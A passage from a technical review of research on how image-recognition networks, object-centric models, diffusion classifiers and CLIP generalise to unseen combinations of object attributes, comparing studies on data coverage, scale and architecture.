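*When and How CNNs Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Category-Viewpoint Combinations* (2022), by Spandan Madan and colleagues, had already reported the benefit of varied combinations. The network had to name both an object and the angle from which it was seen. Training on more combinations of object and angle improved accuracy on those left out of training, even when the total number of images stayed the same.

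### Three phases as coverage rises

Uselis and colleagues also examined how the embeddings change with coverage. They trained separate networks at different levels of coverage and sorted the results into three phases:

| coverage | concept values readable from the embeddings | accuracy on unseen combinations | arrangement of the embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 10% | less than 80% | about chance | tangled |
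| 25% to 75% | about 100% | 60% to 80% | partly additive |
| above 75% | about 100% | above 90% on most datasets | strongly additive, nearly at right angles |

The second column shows the score of a new linear classifier trained on the finished embeddings, using images of all combinations, including those missing from the original training. A score of 100% means that the embeddings contain the information needed to classify every combination. But in the middle phase, a classifier trained only on seen combinations could not use that information reliably on unseen ones. The network separates red from green and 0 from 6, but the boundary that works for the seen combinations is in the wrong place for some of the unseen ones.

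To measure how additive the embeddings are, they gave each concept value one vector and compared the sums with the actual embeddings:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_x \lVert f(x) - (u_{\text{colour}} + u_{\text{digit}}) \rVert^2}{\sum_x \lVert f(x) - \bar f \rVert^2}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the embedding of image *x*, measured from the same origin as the sums, and $\bar f$ is the average embedding. An $R^2$ of 1 means addition reproduces every embedding exactly. In the highest phase, $R^2$ was above 0.8.

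Meeting that threshold does not guarantee correct answers. In the earlier example with a strong interaction, red squares lie at (1, 1), blue squares at (3, 1), red circles at (1, 4) and blue circles at (1.5, 4). The best additive fit misses each point by 0.375, so the squared errors add up to 0.56, compared with a total spread of 11.69. This gives an $R^2$ of 0.95, but a classifier trained without blue circles labels them red. $R^2$ is high because most of the spread comes from the large difference between squares and circles, so an error in the smaller difference between colours barely lowers it. $R^2$ and accuracy also rise together as coverage grows, so these experiments cannot establish that additive embeddings cause the improvement in accuracy.

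The boundaries between phases are rough. Uselis and colleagues start the middle phase at 25% coverage in one place and at 10% in another. The lowest phase has a simple explanation on some datasets. With ten digits and ten colours, 10% coverage gives each value only one partner, so again no network could tell colour from shape. With the 14 values of FSprites, one partner per value is 7% coverage. Only PUG, with 60 animals and 60 backgrounds, can have several partners per value below 10%.

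### Percentage of the grid or number of partners

Training sets that cover the same percentage of combinations can differ greatly in how many combinations include each value. At 10% coverage, each colour appears with one shape on average if there are ten colours and ten shapes, but with ten shapes if there are 100 of each.

Uselis and colleagues report that accuracy on unseen combinations rose with the number of values, even when they held the number of partners per value fixed. With two partners per value, going from three values to ten lowers coverage from 67% to 20%, so accuracy should have fallen if percentage coverage determined it. A likely reason it rose is that shortcuts are less useful in a larger grid. A network can memorise six combinations more easily than 20, so with more values it may be simpler to learn each value separately.

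An experiment outside image classification also supports this. In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025), robots learned to carry out commands made of a verb, an adjective and a noun. In every version, they trained on a third of the possible commands. With six verbs, six adjectives and five nouns, they succeeded on 85.1% of new commands. With four verbs, four adjectives and three nouns, they succeeded on 29%. The larger vocabulary also meant more training commands (60 rather than 16), so it is unclear whether vocabulary size or the number of examples made the difference.

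### How close the test is to the training data

Coverage does not measure how much a test combination differs from the ones a network has seen. With two concepts, every unseen combination of known values shares one value with some training combination. With three or more, the overlap can vary, and Camposampiero and colleagues control it with their similarity index, *c*. The test image that has least in common with its nearest training image determines *c*.

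Suppose the objects are small or large, red or blue, and balls or cubes. The researchers reserve three values, "small", "blue" and "cube", and use the number of reserved values in an image to decide whether it belongs in training or in the test:

| example | reserved values | *c* = 2 | *c* = 1 | *c* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| large red ball | 0 | training | training | training |
| small red ball | 1 | training | training | test |
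| small blue ball | 2 | training | test | test |
| small blue cube | 3 | test | test | test |

For the small blue cube, when *c* is 2, the training set contains small blue balls, which share two values with it. When *c* is 1, the nearest training images, such as small red balls, share only one. When *c* is 0, the training set contains only large red balls, which share none, so recognising the cube is extrapolation.

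The index describes the hardest images in a test. When *c* is 1, the test also includes small blue balls, which share two values with the small red balls in training.

Tests with more overlap can make a network look more compositional than it is, because it can succeed without separating every concept. For example, a network might learn "small cube" as a single unit instead of learning "small" and "cube". When *c* is 2, it can still recognise a small blue cube, because training includes small red cubes and it only has to combine "small cube" with "blue". When *c* is 1, it fails because it has seen no small cubes of any colour and so could not have learned that unit.

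In the small example, the number of training combinations falls from seven to four to one as the index falls, which would make any drop in accuracy hard to interpret. In the real experiments, the researchers adjusted the ranges of reserved values to keep the numbers of images and combinations constant. They report the excluded share as about 60% in one place and 40% in another, so coverage was probably in the middle of the range Uselis and colleagues tested.

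### What 5,000 training runs found

Camposampiero and colleagues trained more than 5,000 networks on six datasets, including MPI3D, Shapes3D and dSprites. They used held-out images of seen combinations to choose which version of each network to keep, as a developer would have to, so their networks did not have the advantage that Uselis and colleagues gave theirs.

Almost every network was perfect at the top of the scale, where the test contains only seen combinations, and none generalised properly at zero. Between these ends, accuracy usually rose with the index. The change was sharp on dSprites and Shapes3D, where most networks scored near 100% when test images shared at least two values with training images but did poorly when the index was 1. On other datasets it was more gradual, and some networks failed even with more overlap.

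ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, had an accuracy on unseen combinations of 41.6% on MPI3D, 33.9% on Cars3D (rendered cars), 24.7% on CLEVR (scenes of simple solids) and 11.3% on I-RAVEN (visual puzzles). These figures look worse than Uselis and colleagues' partly because an answer counts as correct only if every label is right. With 80% accuracy per label and independent errors, all six labels are right only 26% of the time.

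The type of network made some difference. Plain fully connected networks did worst, and ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional design, did best among the standard ones. Networks pretrained on ImageNet generally did worse than networks trained from scratch. Camposampiero and colleagues also trained some networks for up to 240 times as many steps, because networks sometimes begin to generalise long after memorising their training data, but this did not help. Giving each attribute its own network helped much more than any of these changes, but made the model several times larger.

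Removing combinations of just two attributes at a time gave accuracies 11.6% higher on average than the test built with the index. That method leaves out only about 10% of the data, so the test is easier. It also needs a separate training run for each pair of attributes, so six attributes take 15 runs, whereas the test built with the index needs one. The ranking of network types was broadly the same with both methods.

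In the closest earlier study, *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (2022), Lukas Schott and colleagues found that the design features meant to help networks generalise were not sufficient. They removed only one corner of the space of combinations from the training data, so a test image could share all but one of its values with a training image. Camposampiero and colleagues got similar results on dSprites and Shapes3D but much higher accuracy on MPI3D. The difference on MPI3D is hard to explain because the two groups prepared the images differently and used different models, and Schott and colleagues had their networks predict numerical values instead of classes.

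### The case for scale

In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) reach an apparently opposite conclusion, that ordinary networks generalise to new combinations if developers simply increase the data and model size. The first version, from July 2025, was titled *Scale leads to compositional generalization*, but they softened the title in a revision that October.

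Most of the experiments use lists of numbers instead of images. Each task combines up to *K* of *M* modules, and each module is a table of weights. Adding the chosen tables produces a small network that turns one list of numbers into another. In a much simplified example, module A multiplies a number by 2 and module B multiplies it by 3, so the task "A and B" multiplies it by 5. A second network, the learner, receives the input and a description of the task, and must produce the same output. The learner is then tested on module combinations that were absent from its training.

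With 16 modules and up to three components per task, a large enough learner predicted the outputs for new combinations almost perfectly. The $R^2$ between predicted and correct outputs was 1.00 when the task description listed the modules directly or in words, and 0.95 to 0.98 when it was scrambled or consisted only of examples. The number of training tasks needed for this grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks. Given enough training tasks, larger learners did better.

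To explain why size might help, Redhardt and colleagues prove that a network can approximate any such family of tasks with a number of neurons that grows only in proportion to *M*, the number of modules. A network that memorised every task separately would need exponentially more, so composition takes far fewer neurons when there are many modules. The proof shows that a compositional solution exists, but they say it is still an open question when ordinary training is guaranteed to find it.

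### Volume or coverage

Much of the disagreement arises because the two groups use "more data" to mean different things. Uselis and colleagues added images of the same combinations, whereas Redhardt and colleagues added new combinations, either by enlarging the set of possible tasks or by holding fewer of them out, and drew fresh inputs throughout. Both groups find that accuracy on unseen combinations improves when training includes more of the other combinations.

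They also agree about when scale cannot help. Redhardt and colleagues found that learners generalised poorly when some groups of modules never appeared together with the rest in training. They prove that such data fit more than one set of modules, much as the two separate blocks fit more than one set of vectors. The fourfold-data test with one partner per value has the same defect, so by their condition, scaling should have failed there.

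Results differ on how many of the possible combinations the training data must cover. Uselis and colleagues' networks needed more than 75% to pass 90% accuracy on most datasets, while Redhardt and colleagues held out most of the possible tasks in many of their experiments and still saw good generalisation. The size of the space may explain part of the difference. One per cent of a million tasks is 10,000, enough to show each of a few dozen modules in hundreds of settings. The grids in Uselis and colleagues' experiments had at most 3,600 cells, and most had 196 or fewer.

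The other likely reason is that Redhardt and colleagues' learners usually receive a description that names the components. An image classifier has to find them in the pixels, where colour and shape appear together and it can use one as a shortcut for the other. Their test that gave the learner examples instead of a description is closer to image classification. The learner still succeeded, but its inputs were short lists of numbers, with nothing like lighting or overlapping objects.

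Describing the components to a network isn't enough for it to generalise either. In *COGITAO*, Taoudi-Benchekroun, Troyan and colleagues (2026) trained networks to transform coloured shapes on a grid, for instance by rotating a shape and then moving it. The networks received an ordered list of the transformations. After 100,000 training examples per experiment, they did well on sequences from training but consistently failed on new combinations of the same steps. Networks with more parameters did not do substantially better. These tasks may be harder than adding weights because the order of the steps matters, and some tests used longer sequences than any in training. But the results weaken the case that scale is generally enough, at least when each network trains on a limited set of combinations.

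Experiments by Redhardt and colleagues and by Uselis and colleagues both found linear structure in networks that generalise, but their results seem to conflict. In Redhardt and colleagues' experiments, the better a linear classifier could read the components from a network's internal activations, the better the network generalised. In Uselis and colleagues' experiments, a linear classifier could fully read the values long before accuracy on unseen combinations was high. However, the two groups measured this differently. Uselis and colleagues trained the classifier on all combinations, whereas Redhardt and colleagues tested theirs on held-out ones, so their classifier apparently had to generalise too.

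In Redhardt and colleagues' experiments with unequal frequencies, having a few modules that appeared much more often than the others did no harm, but having a few that appeared rarely noticeably reduced performance. If the same is true of images, a developer with many pictures of red cars and few of green ones would gain little by adding more red cars, and would gain more by adding pictures of many kinds of green objects. This is difficult to check on ordinary photographs because, as Redhardt and colleagues acknowledge, the process that generates real data is mostly unknown. Without a list of the factors and their values, nobody can calculate what share of the combinations a dataset covers.

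## Does building structure into the model help?

Developers who cannot check the coverage of their data can instead try changing the model so that it represents factors or objects separately and can learn from fewer combinations. Researchers have tried changing the embedding, how the model divides up an image, its layers, and how it chooses a label.

### Giving each factor its own coordinates

In a disentangled representation, each factor has its own coordinates. For a drawing of one shape, the first number might give the horizontal position, the second the size and the third the kind of shape, so moving the shape sideways changes only the first number. A square in a position where the model has seen only other shapes is then a new combination of familiar values, and many researchers expected models with such representations to handle it.

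Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, tested this with autoencoders. An autoencoder has an encoder that compresses an image into a few numbers and a decoder that redraws the image from them. Some of the models had an extra penalty in training that pushes the numbers to vary independently. The models then had to redraw images that the training set lacked. On dSprites, there were three levels of difficulty:

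- The easiest test removed one small group of images, namely small ellipses at certain angles in the bottom right corner.
- A harder test removed every square in the right half of the image, whatever its size or angle. Squares on the left and other shapes on the right stayed in.
- The hardest test removed everything in the right half, which makes it extrapolation.

Every model passed the easiest test and failed the other two, and the more disentangled models did no better than the rest. Passing the easiest test takes little composition, because the training set still includes nearly identical images, such as slightly larger ellipses in the same corner. When the training images had no squares in the right half, the less disentangled models tended to draw a blob in the correct place, while the more disentangled ones drew the most similar shape they had seen there. Even a decoder given the true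 value of every factor, with no encoder, failed to draw the missing squares.

Liang, Qian and colleagues offer an explanation from a simpler task in *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (2025). They trained a decoder to draw one blurred dot from its *x* and *y* coordinates, which entered the network through separate units. The training images covered every *x* and every *y* but included no dots in the middle of the image. When given a position in the middle, the network drew several dots, each at the right *x* or the right *y*, as if it had overlaid training images. Its later layers had mixed the two separate coordinates. The network generalised only when its design or its training images forced it to turn each coordinate into an image-sized pattern, such as a vertical stripe for *x* and a horizontal stripe for *y*, which cross where the dot belongs.

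A decoder's mistakes would not matter to a classifier if the encoder had represented the image correctly, so in *Lost in Latent Space*, Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022) examined the encoders. Even in models that were highly disentangled on the training images, the encoder misplaced unseen combinations in the latent space, shifting them towards combinations from training. The same errors appeared when they dropped the decoder and used labels to train the encoder to output the factor values directly.

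These failures are consistent with Uselis and colleagues' proofs, which assume that the embeddings of all combinations, including unseen ones, follow the additive pattern. An encoder's embeddings can follow that pattern exactly for the combinations it was trained on and still depart from it for the others.

The models correctly handled pairings of floor colour and wall colour that were left out of training, because each colour has its own pixels and an encoder can read them separately. They failed on new combinations of shape and position, which jointly determine the same pixels. Brady and colleagues' encoders showed a similar pattern, with nearly perfect accuracy on new pairs of animals that never overlapped. Most of the 2022 evidence consists of plots and sample images from typical models, so the size of the errors is hard to judge.

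### Dividing an image among slots

Object-centric models separate the objects in an image before representing their properties. Most use slot attention, which Francesco Locatello and colleagues introduced in 2020. An encoder turns the image into one feature vector $x_i$ per region, and a small set of vectors $s_k$, the slots, compete for the regions. Leaving out some learned transformations, each round computes

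$$a_{ik} = \frac{\exp(s_k \cdot x_i)}{\sum_l \exp(s_l \cdot x_i)}, \qquad s_k \leftarrow \frac{\sum_i a_{ik}\, x_i}{\sum_i a_{ik}}$$

The share $a_{ik}$ is the part of region *i* that goes to slot *k*, and the shares of each region add up to 1. If a region has a similarity of 2 to one slot and 0 to another, the first slot gets 88% of it and the second 12%. Each slot then becomes the weighted average of its regions, which makes it more similar to them in the next round. After a few rounds, each slot ideally holds one object. CoLa divides Chinese characters into parts in much the same way. During training, a decoder draws every slot separately and sets how much each slot contributes to each pixel, so one object can hide another. This would not be possible if the slots' images were simply added together.

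In *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation*, Montero, Bowers and Malhotra (2024) repeated the harder redrawing tests with a slot model. In one test, they left half the colours of a pill-shaped object out of the training data. The slot model's error on those colours was 9.8, and an ordinary autoencoder's was 180.3. They report that drawings with an error below 20 usually look perfect.

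The slot model did worse when training left out half the rotations of a heart. It seemed to identify the shape and angle but drew them badly. The error was only 3.1, well below 10, the level at which such drawings look right according to the paper, possibly because the faults affect few pixels. The paper's explanation is that the notch of a heart at a new angle is a new local pattern, which the model never learned to draw.

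To check this, they built a dataset from the 12 pentominoes, shapes made of five equal squares. All the shapes consist of straight lines and right angles, so a new rotation of one shape contains only local patterns that already appeared in other shapes during training. A simplified model with a single slot, which separates the shape from its background, redrew the unseen rotations well. It could also redraw shapes that were missing from training altogether. These shapes are made of familiar lines and corners, much as new radicals are made of familiar strokes. The error was 2.5 with one shape missing, 2.6 with three and 6.4 with six.

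But the slot model could redraw a shape without recognising it. When a classifier read the shape from the slot, its accuracy fell from 97.7% on familiar combinations to 49.9% on unseen rotations, perhaps because a model can redraw a shape piece by piece without representing which shape it is. Accuracy was lower in both cases with the ordinary autoencoder, falling from 49.0% to 25.8%. Montero and colleagues used only one training run per test.

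*Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study that tests recognition with questions about images, such as how many objects of a given material there are. It used three rendered worlds with three to six objects per scene. The researchers reserved 20% of the combinations of object properties for the test and trained on progressively smaller sets of the others (80%, 40% and 20% of all combinations in two of the worlds, and 10%, 5% and 1% in Super-CLEVR). A second network, the reader, received the question and either DINOv2's 256 patch embeddings of the image or seven slots computed from them.

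The table gives accuracy in percent on unseen combinations, after training on the largest, middle and smallest sets.

| | patches, small reader | slots, small reader | patches, large reader | slots, large reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVRTex | 69.5 / 58.8 / 50.0 | 76.5 / 71.1 / 55.6 | 85.4 / 70.3 / 55.4 | 82.5 / 73.3 / 55.5 |
| Super-CLEVR | 60.9 / 57.0 / 49.7 | 60.6 / 58.6 / 50.9 | 68.1 / 63.0 / 51.7 | 64.6 / 60.8 / 52.1 |
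| MOVi-C | 57.5 / 53.6 / 51.4 | 58.5 / 54.7 / 53.0 | 60.0 / 56.0 / 54.0 | 59.2 / 55.6 / 54.0 |

Kapl and colleagues conclude that slots work better in the harder settings. With the small reader, this holds in all three worlds, though the gain is large only on CLEVRTex. With the large reader, the advantage in the hardest setting is at most 0.4 percentage points. Slots also require less computation, because the reader processes seven vectors instead of 256. On the largest training set of Super-CLEVR, patches needed about 1.5 times as much computation to match slots. The slot models had additional training on each set's images, while DINOv2 had none, and this may account for some of their lead.

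Another of their results shows that even a perfect object-centric encoder doesn't guarantee high accuracy on unseen combinations when the training data covers few of the possible ones. They gave the downstream model a correct list of every object's properties instead of an image. On CLEVRTex, the model was almost perfect on unseen combinations after training on 80% of all possible combinations, but struggled to reach 80% accuracy after training on 20%.

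### A separate network for each factor

Structure can also go into the layers. In the tests that Camposampiero and colleagues built with their similarity index, giving each attribute its own network raised accuracy by 21 percentage points on average over ConvNeXt, the best standard design. But six attributes need six networks. Their Attribute Invariant Networks keep only a small part of each network separate:

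1. For each attribute, a separate encoder consisting of one convolutional layer extracts features from the image.
2. One large shared network processes each attribute's features in a separate pass.
3. A small classifier for each attribute reads the result of that attribute's pass and predicts its value.

For attribute *i*, with encoder $h_i$, shared network *m* and classifier $g_i$, the prediction is

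$$f_i(x) = g_i(m(h_i(x)))$$

When the model gets a colour wrong, training adjusts the colour encoder, the colour classifier and the shared network, but not the shape encoder. In an ordinary network, errors on every attribute adjust the same first layer.

The table shows the percentage of images of unseen combinations for which the model predicted every label correctly. ResNet-18 is the ordinary network that the other two designs build on.

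| | ResNet-18 | Attribute Invariant Network | separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 41.6 | 54.0 | 70.8 |
| Cars3D | 33.9 | 43.9 | 46.7 |
| CLEVR | 24.7 | 54.3 | 54.0 |
| I-RAVEN | 11.3 | 66.2 | 76.1 |

Camposampiero and colleagues report an average improvement of 23.43% across all six datasets. This must mean percentage points, because accuracy on I-RAVEN alone rose almost sixfold, so the average relative gain would be far higher. The new design comes close to separate networks on Cars3D and matches them on CLEVR, but is 17 points behind them on MPI3D.

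The reported extra parameters fall from 300–600% of the original network to 6.4–16%, depending on the number of attributes. The headline comparison of 600% with 16% uses the top of each range. With three to six attributes, separate networks would have 300–600% of the original parameters in total, so the true extra is probably 200–500%. The saving is in parameters more than in computation, because the shared network still has to run once per attribute.

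Despite being called attribute-invariant, the model may predict a different shape when only the object's colour changes. The accompanying theorem shows only that errors on one attribute do not adjust another attribute's encoder. The shape encoder still receives the colours in the image. As in the earlier example of coloured digits, a network trained only to name digits can learn to treat red as evidence against 6, even if it is separate from the colour network. Camposampiero and colleagues acknowledge that neither design ensures complete independence. That may be one reason even fully separate networks got at least one label wrong on 24% to 53% of the images in these four datasets.

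### Classifying with an image generator

Tian and colleagues used an image generator only to help train CLIP. The diffusion classifier, which Alexander Li and colleagues published in 2023, uses a generator such as Stable Diffusion to choose the label.

Developers train a diffusion model by adding random noise to captioned images and having the model predict the noise from the noisy image and the caption. A good caption makes this easier. If the noise hides most of an object, the words "red cube" help the model work out what is underneath and therefore what the noise must be. To classify an image *x*, the method adds noise ε to it, runs the model once with each candidate caption *c*, and picks the caption with the smallest average error:

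$$\hat{c} = \arg\min_{c} \; \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon} \left[ \lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c) \rVert^2 \right]$$

Here $x_t$ is the image with noise of strength $t$ added, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the model's prediction of that noise. If the average error were 0.110 with "a photo of a red cube" and 0.118 with "a photo of a blue cube", the method would label the image a red cube. Averaging over many noise samples makes the method slow. With 100 samples per label, choosing among 32 labels takes 3,200 runs of the model for one image.

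Brady and colleagues' theoretical argument for generation assumes a decoder that draws separate slots. Stable Diffusion does not have one, so the argument does not cover this method, and evidence on whether the method works has to come from experiments.

Pearson, Wray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalisation in VLMs and Diffusion Models*, compared the diffusion classifier with CLIP and with ViLT, which processes words and image patches together in one network. They fine-tuned all three models on rendered images of some combinations of eight colours and four shapes, then tested them on other combinations. These were "unseen" only in that the fine-tuning images did not include them. CLIP could already recognise most of the unseen single objects before any fine-tuning, scoring 87.4%.

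For single objects, the models chose among all 32 pairs. For two objects, the label described one of them, and the wrong answers were either unrelated or included swaps. If the image showed a yellow cube and a cyan cone, the swapped labels were "yellow cone" and "cyan cube". For relations, the swapped versions of "cube left sphere" were "cube right sphere" and "sphere left cube". The table gives accuracy in percent on unseen combinations after fine-tuning.

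| | CLIP | ViLT | diffusion classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| single objects | 91.2 | 77.2 | 99.5 |
| two objects, unrelated wrong answers | 80.2 | 99.3 | 72.8 |
| two objects, with swapped labels | 23.4 | 83.5 | 73.0 |
| relations, unrelated wrong answers | 94.1 | 65.0 | 87.2 |
| relations, with swapped labels | 34.8 | 25.5 | 38.3 |

With swapped labels, guessing among the five possible answers gives 20% accuracy. CLIP falls almost to that level on images of two objects, which suggests that it detects the colours and shapes but not which colour belongs to which shape. The diffusion classifier and ViLT both do much better. ViLT doesn't generate images, so generation is not the only way to link colours to objects. Letting the words interact with individual image patches may matter more.

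The diffusion classifier's 73.0% on unseen pairs is also hard to interpret, because it scored only 51.9% on the pairs it had been fine-tuned on. The unseen pairs may have been easier.

No model could reliably tell left from right. The diffusion classifier scored slightly higher than CLIP, but the difference means little because CLIP's score varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 16 points. ViLT's figure may be a copying error, because the other three numbers in its row are the same as its scores before fine-tuning. When Pearson and colleagues had the fine-tuned generator draw a cylinder beside a cone, it put the cylinder on the left whichever side the prompt named, which was the only arrangement of the two shapes in its fine-tuning data.

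*Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply* (2025) evaluates these classifiers on a wider range of tasks and reports success on position but not on counting, so the failure with left and right may not be general. It also finds that accuracy depends heavily on the image domain. This fits Pearson and colleagues' results for single objects, where fine-tuning on rendered images raised the diffusion classifier's accuracy on unseen pairs from 60.0% to 99.5%.

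### Gains on photographs and on rendered images

Among the recognition tests of slots, separate networks and diffusion classifiers described here, the clearest gains on photographs came on MPI3D. Attribute Invariant Networks added 12 points there, and separate networks added 29. But the MPI3D photographs show staged scenes in which a few known factors vary, and both designs need a label for every factor in every training image. Ordinary photo collections do not have these labels.

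The evidence that slots help with question answering comes only from rendered scenes, although the underlying encoders were trained on real images. Pearson and colleagues' comparison also used only rendered shapes, to rule out misleading cues from backgrounds. Kapl and colleagues cite several studies in which object-centric models that worked on simple scenes did much worse with complex textures or real images. CoLa's lead on historical documents is encouraging, but characters on a page are easier to separate than objects in a street.

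Some evidence on image generation comes from natural photographs. In *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?*, Farid, Sahay and colleagues (2025) trained generators on photographs of faces with four of the eight combinations of gender, hair colour and smile. A diffusion model, which predicts continuous values, produced convincing faces for the missing combinations, while a model that chose image pieces from a fixed list produced badly distorted ones. The successful model has no separate part for each factor, so the training objective seems to matter here as well as the architecture.

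The diffusion model's success also depended on complete descriptions. In a test with simple drawings, Farid and colleagues randomly left out 10% of the factor labels during training, and the model failed on several unseen combinations. Captions on the web usually leave out much more.

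## Do large pretrained models compose, or have they seen the combination before?

Researchers usually don't know which combinations a pretrained model such as CLIP has seen, as they would if they had trained it from scratch. A benchmark may count "sliced bread" as an unseen pair because its own training split has no pictures of it, but the 400 million captioned web images used to train CLIP very probably include many. Plain CLIP correctly named 46.0% of the "unseen" pairs in MIT-States, and that score could come from composition, memory or both.

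To tell composition from prior exposure, researchers check whether the test combinations were in the pretraining data. They search the captions for the words, run a program that tags objects in the images, or make test images so odd that they are unlikely to have appeared online. *CREPE* (2023), an early benchmark of this kind, has a separate test set for each of three public image collections so that combinations can be sorted into seen and unseen. OpenAI has not released CLIP's training set, so most audits examine copies of CLIP that other groups trained on public collections such as LAION-400M.

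### Object combinations missing from the pretraining data

In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) started from two standard retrieval tests, Flickr-1K and COCO-5K, in which the model has to find the photograph that matches a caption or a caption that matches a photograph. For each of the 945 kinds of object in these tests, they counted the pretraining samples in which the caption named the object and a tagging program also found it in the image.

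Let $f(o)$ be that count for object *o*, and let $f_\cap(x)$ be the number of pretraining samples that contain all the objects in test sample *x* together. They kept a test sample only if

$$f_\cap(x) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad f(o) > 0 \ \text{ for every object } o \text{ in } x$$

so the model had met each object but never the full combination. Because the test photographs are real, every combination is at least plausible, unlike "hairy tomato". They then summarised how familiar the single objects were by their geometric mean:

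$$f_{\text{avg}}(x) = \left( \prod_{o \in x} f(o) \right)^{1/n}$$

Here *n* is the number of objects in the sample. If one object has a count of 1,000,000 and the other 100, the geometric mean is 10,000, far below the ordinary average of 500,050. The formula gives a rare object this much influence because it assumes that the model searches for each object independently. The chance of a successful search is then the product of the chances of finding each object, so one unfamiliar object is enough to make the search likely to fail.

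The tests covered CLIP models trained on five collections of 3 million to 400 million images. A search counted as successful if the right item was among the model's first ten results. The models did about as well on new combinations as on ones in the pretraining data when searching for a photograph, and slightly worse on new ones when searching for a caption. In both cases, the success rate rose steadily with the geometric mean. Wiedemer and colleagues conclude that CLIP has learned each kind of object independently and can recombine them, and that rare objects limit its performance.

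The filter excludes only full matches, though. A photograph of a kitchen with eight of the listed objects counts as new if no pretraining sample has all eight, even if every pair of them is common. This may partly explain why 89% to 98% of the samples in the caption search passed the filter, compared with 17% to 44% in the photograph search. The paper's explanation is that photographs contain background objects that captions mention inconsistently. Wiedemer and colleagues leave open the role of partly seen combinations.

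The study also doesn't count a pretraining image that shows two objects as a joint sighting if its caption names only one. The model can often get the right photograph into its first ten answers without recognising everything in it. If only a handful of the photographs show a giraffe, for example, recognising the giraffe is nearly enough. The study is therefore good evidence that the frequency of single objects matters, but weaker evidence that a pair the model has never seen is no harder than a familiar one.

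### Common objects in unusual company

Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, looked at pairs directly. They counted how often 21,718 words appear in the captions of LAION-400M, alone and together. Rare pairs often consist of rare words, so a raw count of pairs would mix up the two. They used pointwise mutual information (PMI) instead:

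$$\text{PMI}(a, b) = \log \frac{p(a, b)}{p(a)\, p(b)}$$

Suppose "broom", "witch" and "muffin" each appear in one caption in 1,000. If the words were unrelated, any two of them would appear together in one caption in a million. If "broom" and "witch" actually share one caption in 10,000, their PMI is ln 100, or about 4.6. If "broom" and "muffin" share only one in ten million, theirs is about −2.3. (Qu and Xie scale the counts differently, which shifts all the values by essentially the same amount.)

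They then chose 200,000 pairs, each combining an ImageNet class with something else, and used a language model to write a caption for each pair and an image generator to illustrate it. They tested whether CLIP could name the ImageNet class in each image. Accuracy was 14 percentage points lower for the 5% of pairs with the lowest PMI than for the 5% with the highest. They describe this as a relative fall of 30%, which implies accuracies of roughly 33% and 47%.

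The correlation between PMI and accuracy was 0.97. Each image is classified either correctly or incorrectly, so a correlation this high must be based on averages over groups of images with similar PMI. The trend across these groups is very regular, and its size is the 14-point gap. Larger versions of CLIP trained on the same data hardly reduced the gap, which was 14.8 points for the smallest of four models and 13.4 for the largest.

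An image generator might draw unusual pairs badly, which would lower CLIP's accuracy for a reason unrelated to composition. To check, Qu and Xie took real ImageNet photographs and pasted a small picture of another object at a random position, covering at most 10% of the image. For the same main object, accuracy still differed by 10 points between pasted objects that often appear with it in captions and those that rarely do. Fine-tuning CLIP on these edited photographs cut the gap to 1 point but made almost no difference on the generated scenes, so the model had probably learned to ignore pasted patches rather than to recognise objects whatever appears beside them.

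### Whether the two findings conflict

Qu and Xie find that how well CLIP recognises an object depends on which other objects appear with it. This would not be expected if CLIP had learned every object independently, as Wiedemer and colleagues conclude. Part of the difference comes from the tasks. In retrieval, the caption usually mentions several of the objects, so each one helps the model find the photograph. In Qu and Xie's test, the second object isn't part of the answer, so it can only serve as a hint or mislead the model.

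The sizes of the effects are also compatible. The 14-point gap is between the two extremes, and most pairs lie between them. A comparison of broad groups, such as all seen against all unseen combinations, could easily show only a small drop, as Wiedemer and colleagues found when models searched for captions. Accuracy can depend on both how often each object appears and which other objects it appears with. Qu and Xie's measure corrects for the frequency of each object, while Wiedemer and colleagues measured co-occurrence only by sorting samples into seen and unseen combinations. Qu and Xie present their work as a further step, not a rebuttal.

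The two measures can lead to opposite predictions for pairs of words that never share a caption. Suppose chance alone would put two common words together in 1,000 captions and two rare words together in one, but neither pair ever appears. The common pair should be easier by the geometric mean but harder by PMI, because its absence is much more surprising. Qu and Xie's images include pairs that never occur together, so the comparison is possible, but neither paper reports it.

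The claim of full independence is harder to defend, because the pasted objects changed CLIP's answer about something else in the photograph, and the change depended on which words appear together in captions. Using context this way can be reasonable. A blurred stick beside a dustpan probably is a broom, and people make the same inference. But it makes a model least reliable on unusual scenes, even if it recognises each object in them well on its own.

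### Things that nobody has photographed

Retrieval tests use existing photographs, which limits how strange the combinations can be. For *Deciphering the Role of Representation Disentanglement*, Abbasi, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2024) created stranger ones by pairing 140 adjectives with the 1,000 ImageNet classes and using an image generator to picture all 140,000 pairs. People removed pictures that didn't clearly show both the object and the attribute. The researchers also removed every pair whose two words appeared in the same caption in any of four public collections, even if the adjective described something else. They also removed every picture that closely matched an image in those collections. About 21,000 pairs remained, including a checkered platypus, a chocolate beaver and a straw bathtub.

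CLIP had to pick the right pair from the whole list of 21,000. A version trained on LAION got 64.6% right, and OpenAI's original model with the same type of image encoder got 52.3%. Smaller encoders lowered these figures by only 3 to 5 points. Two models with an older encoder were trained on much smaller datasets. The one trained on CC got 26.6%, and the one trained on YFCC got 12.2%.

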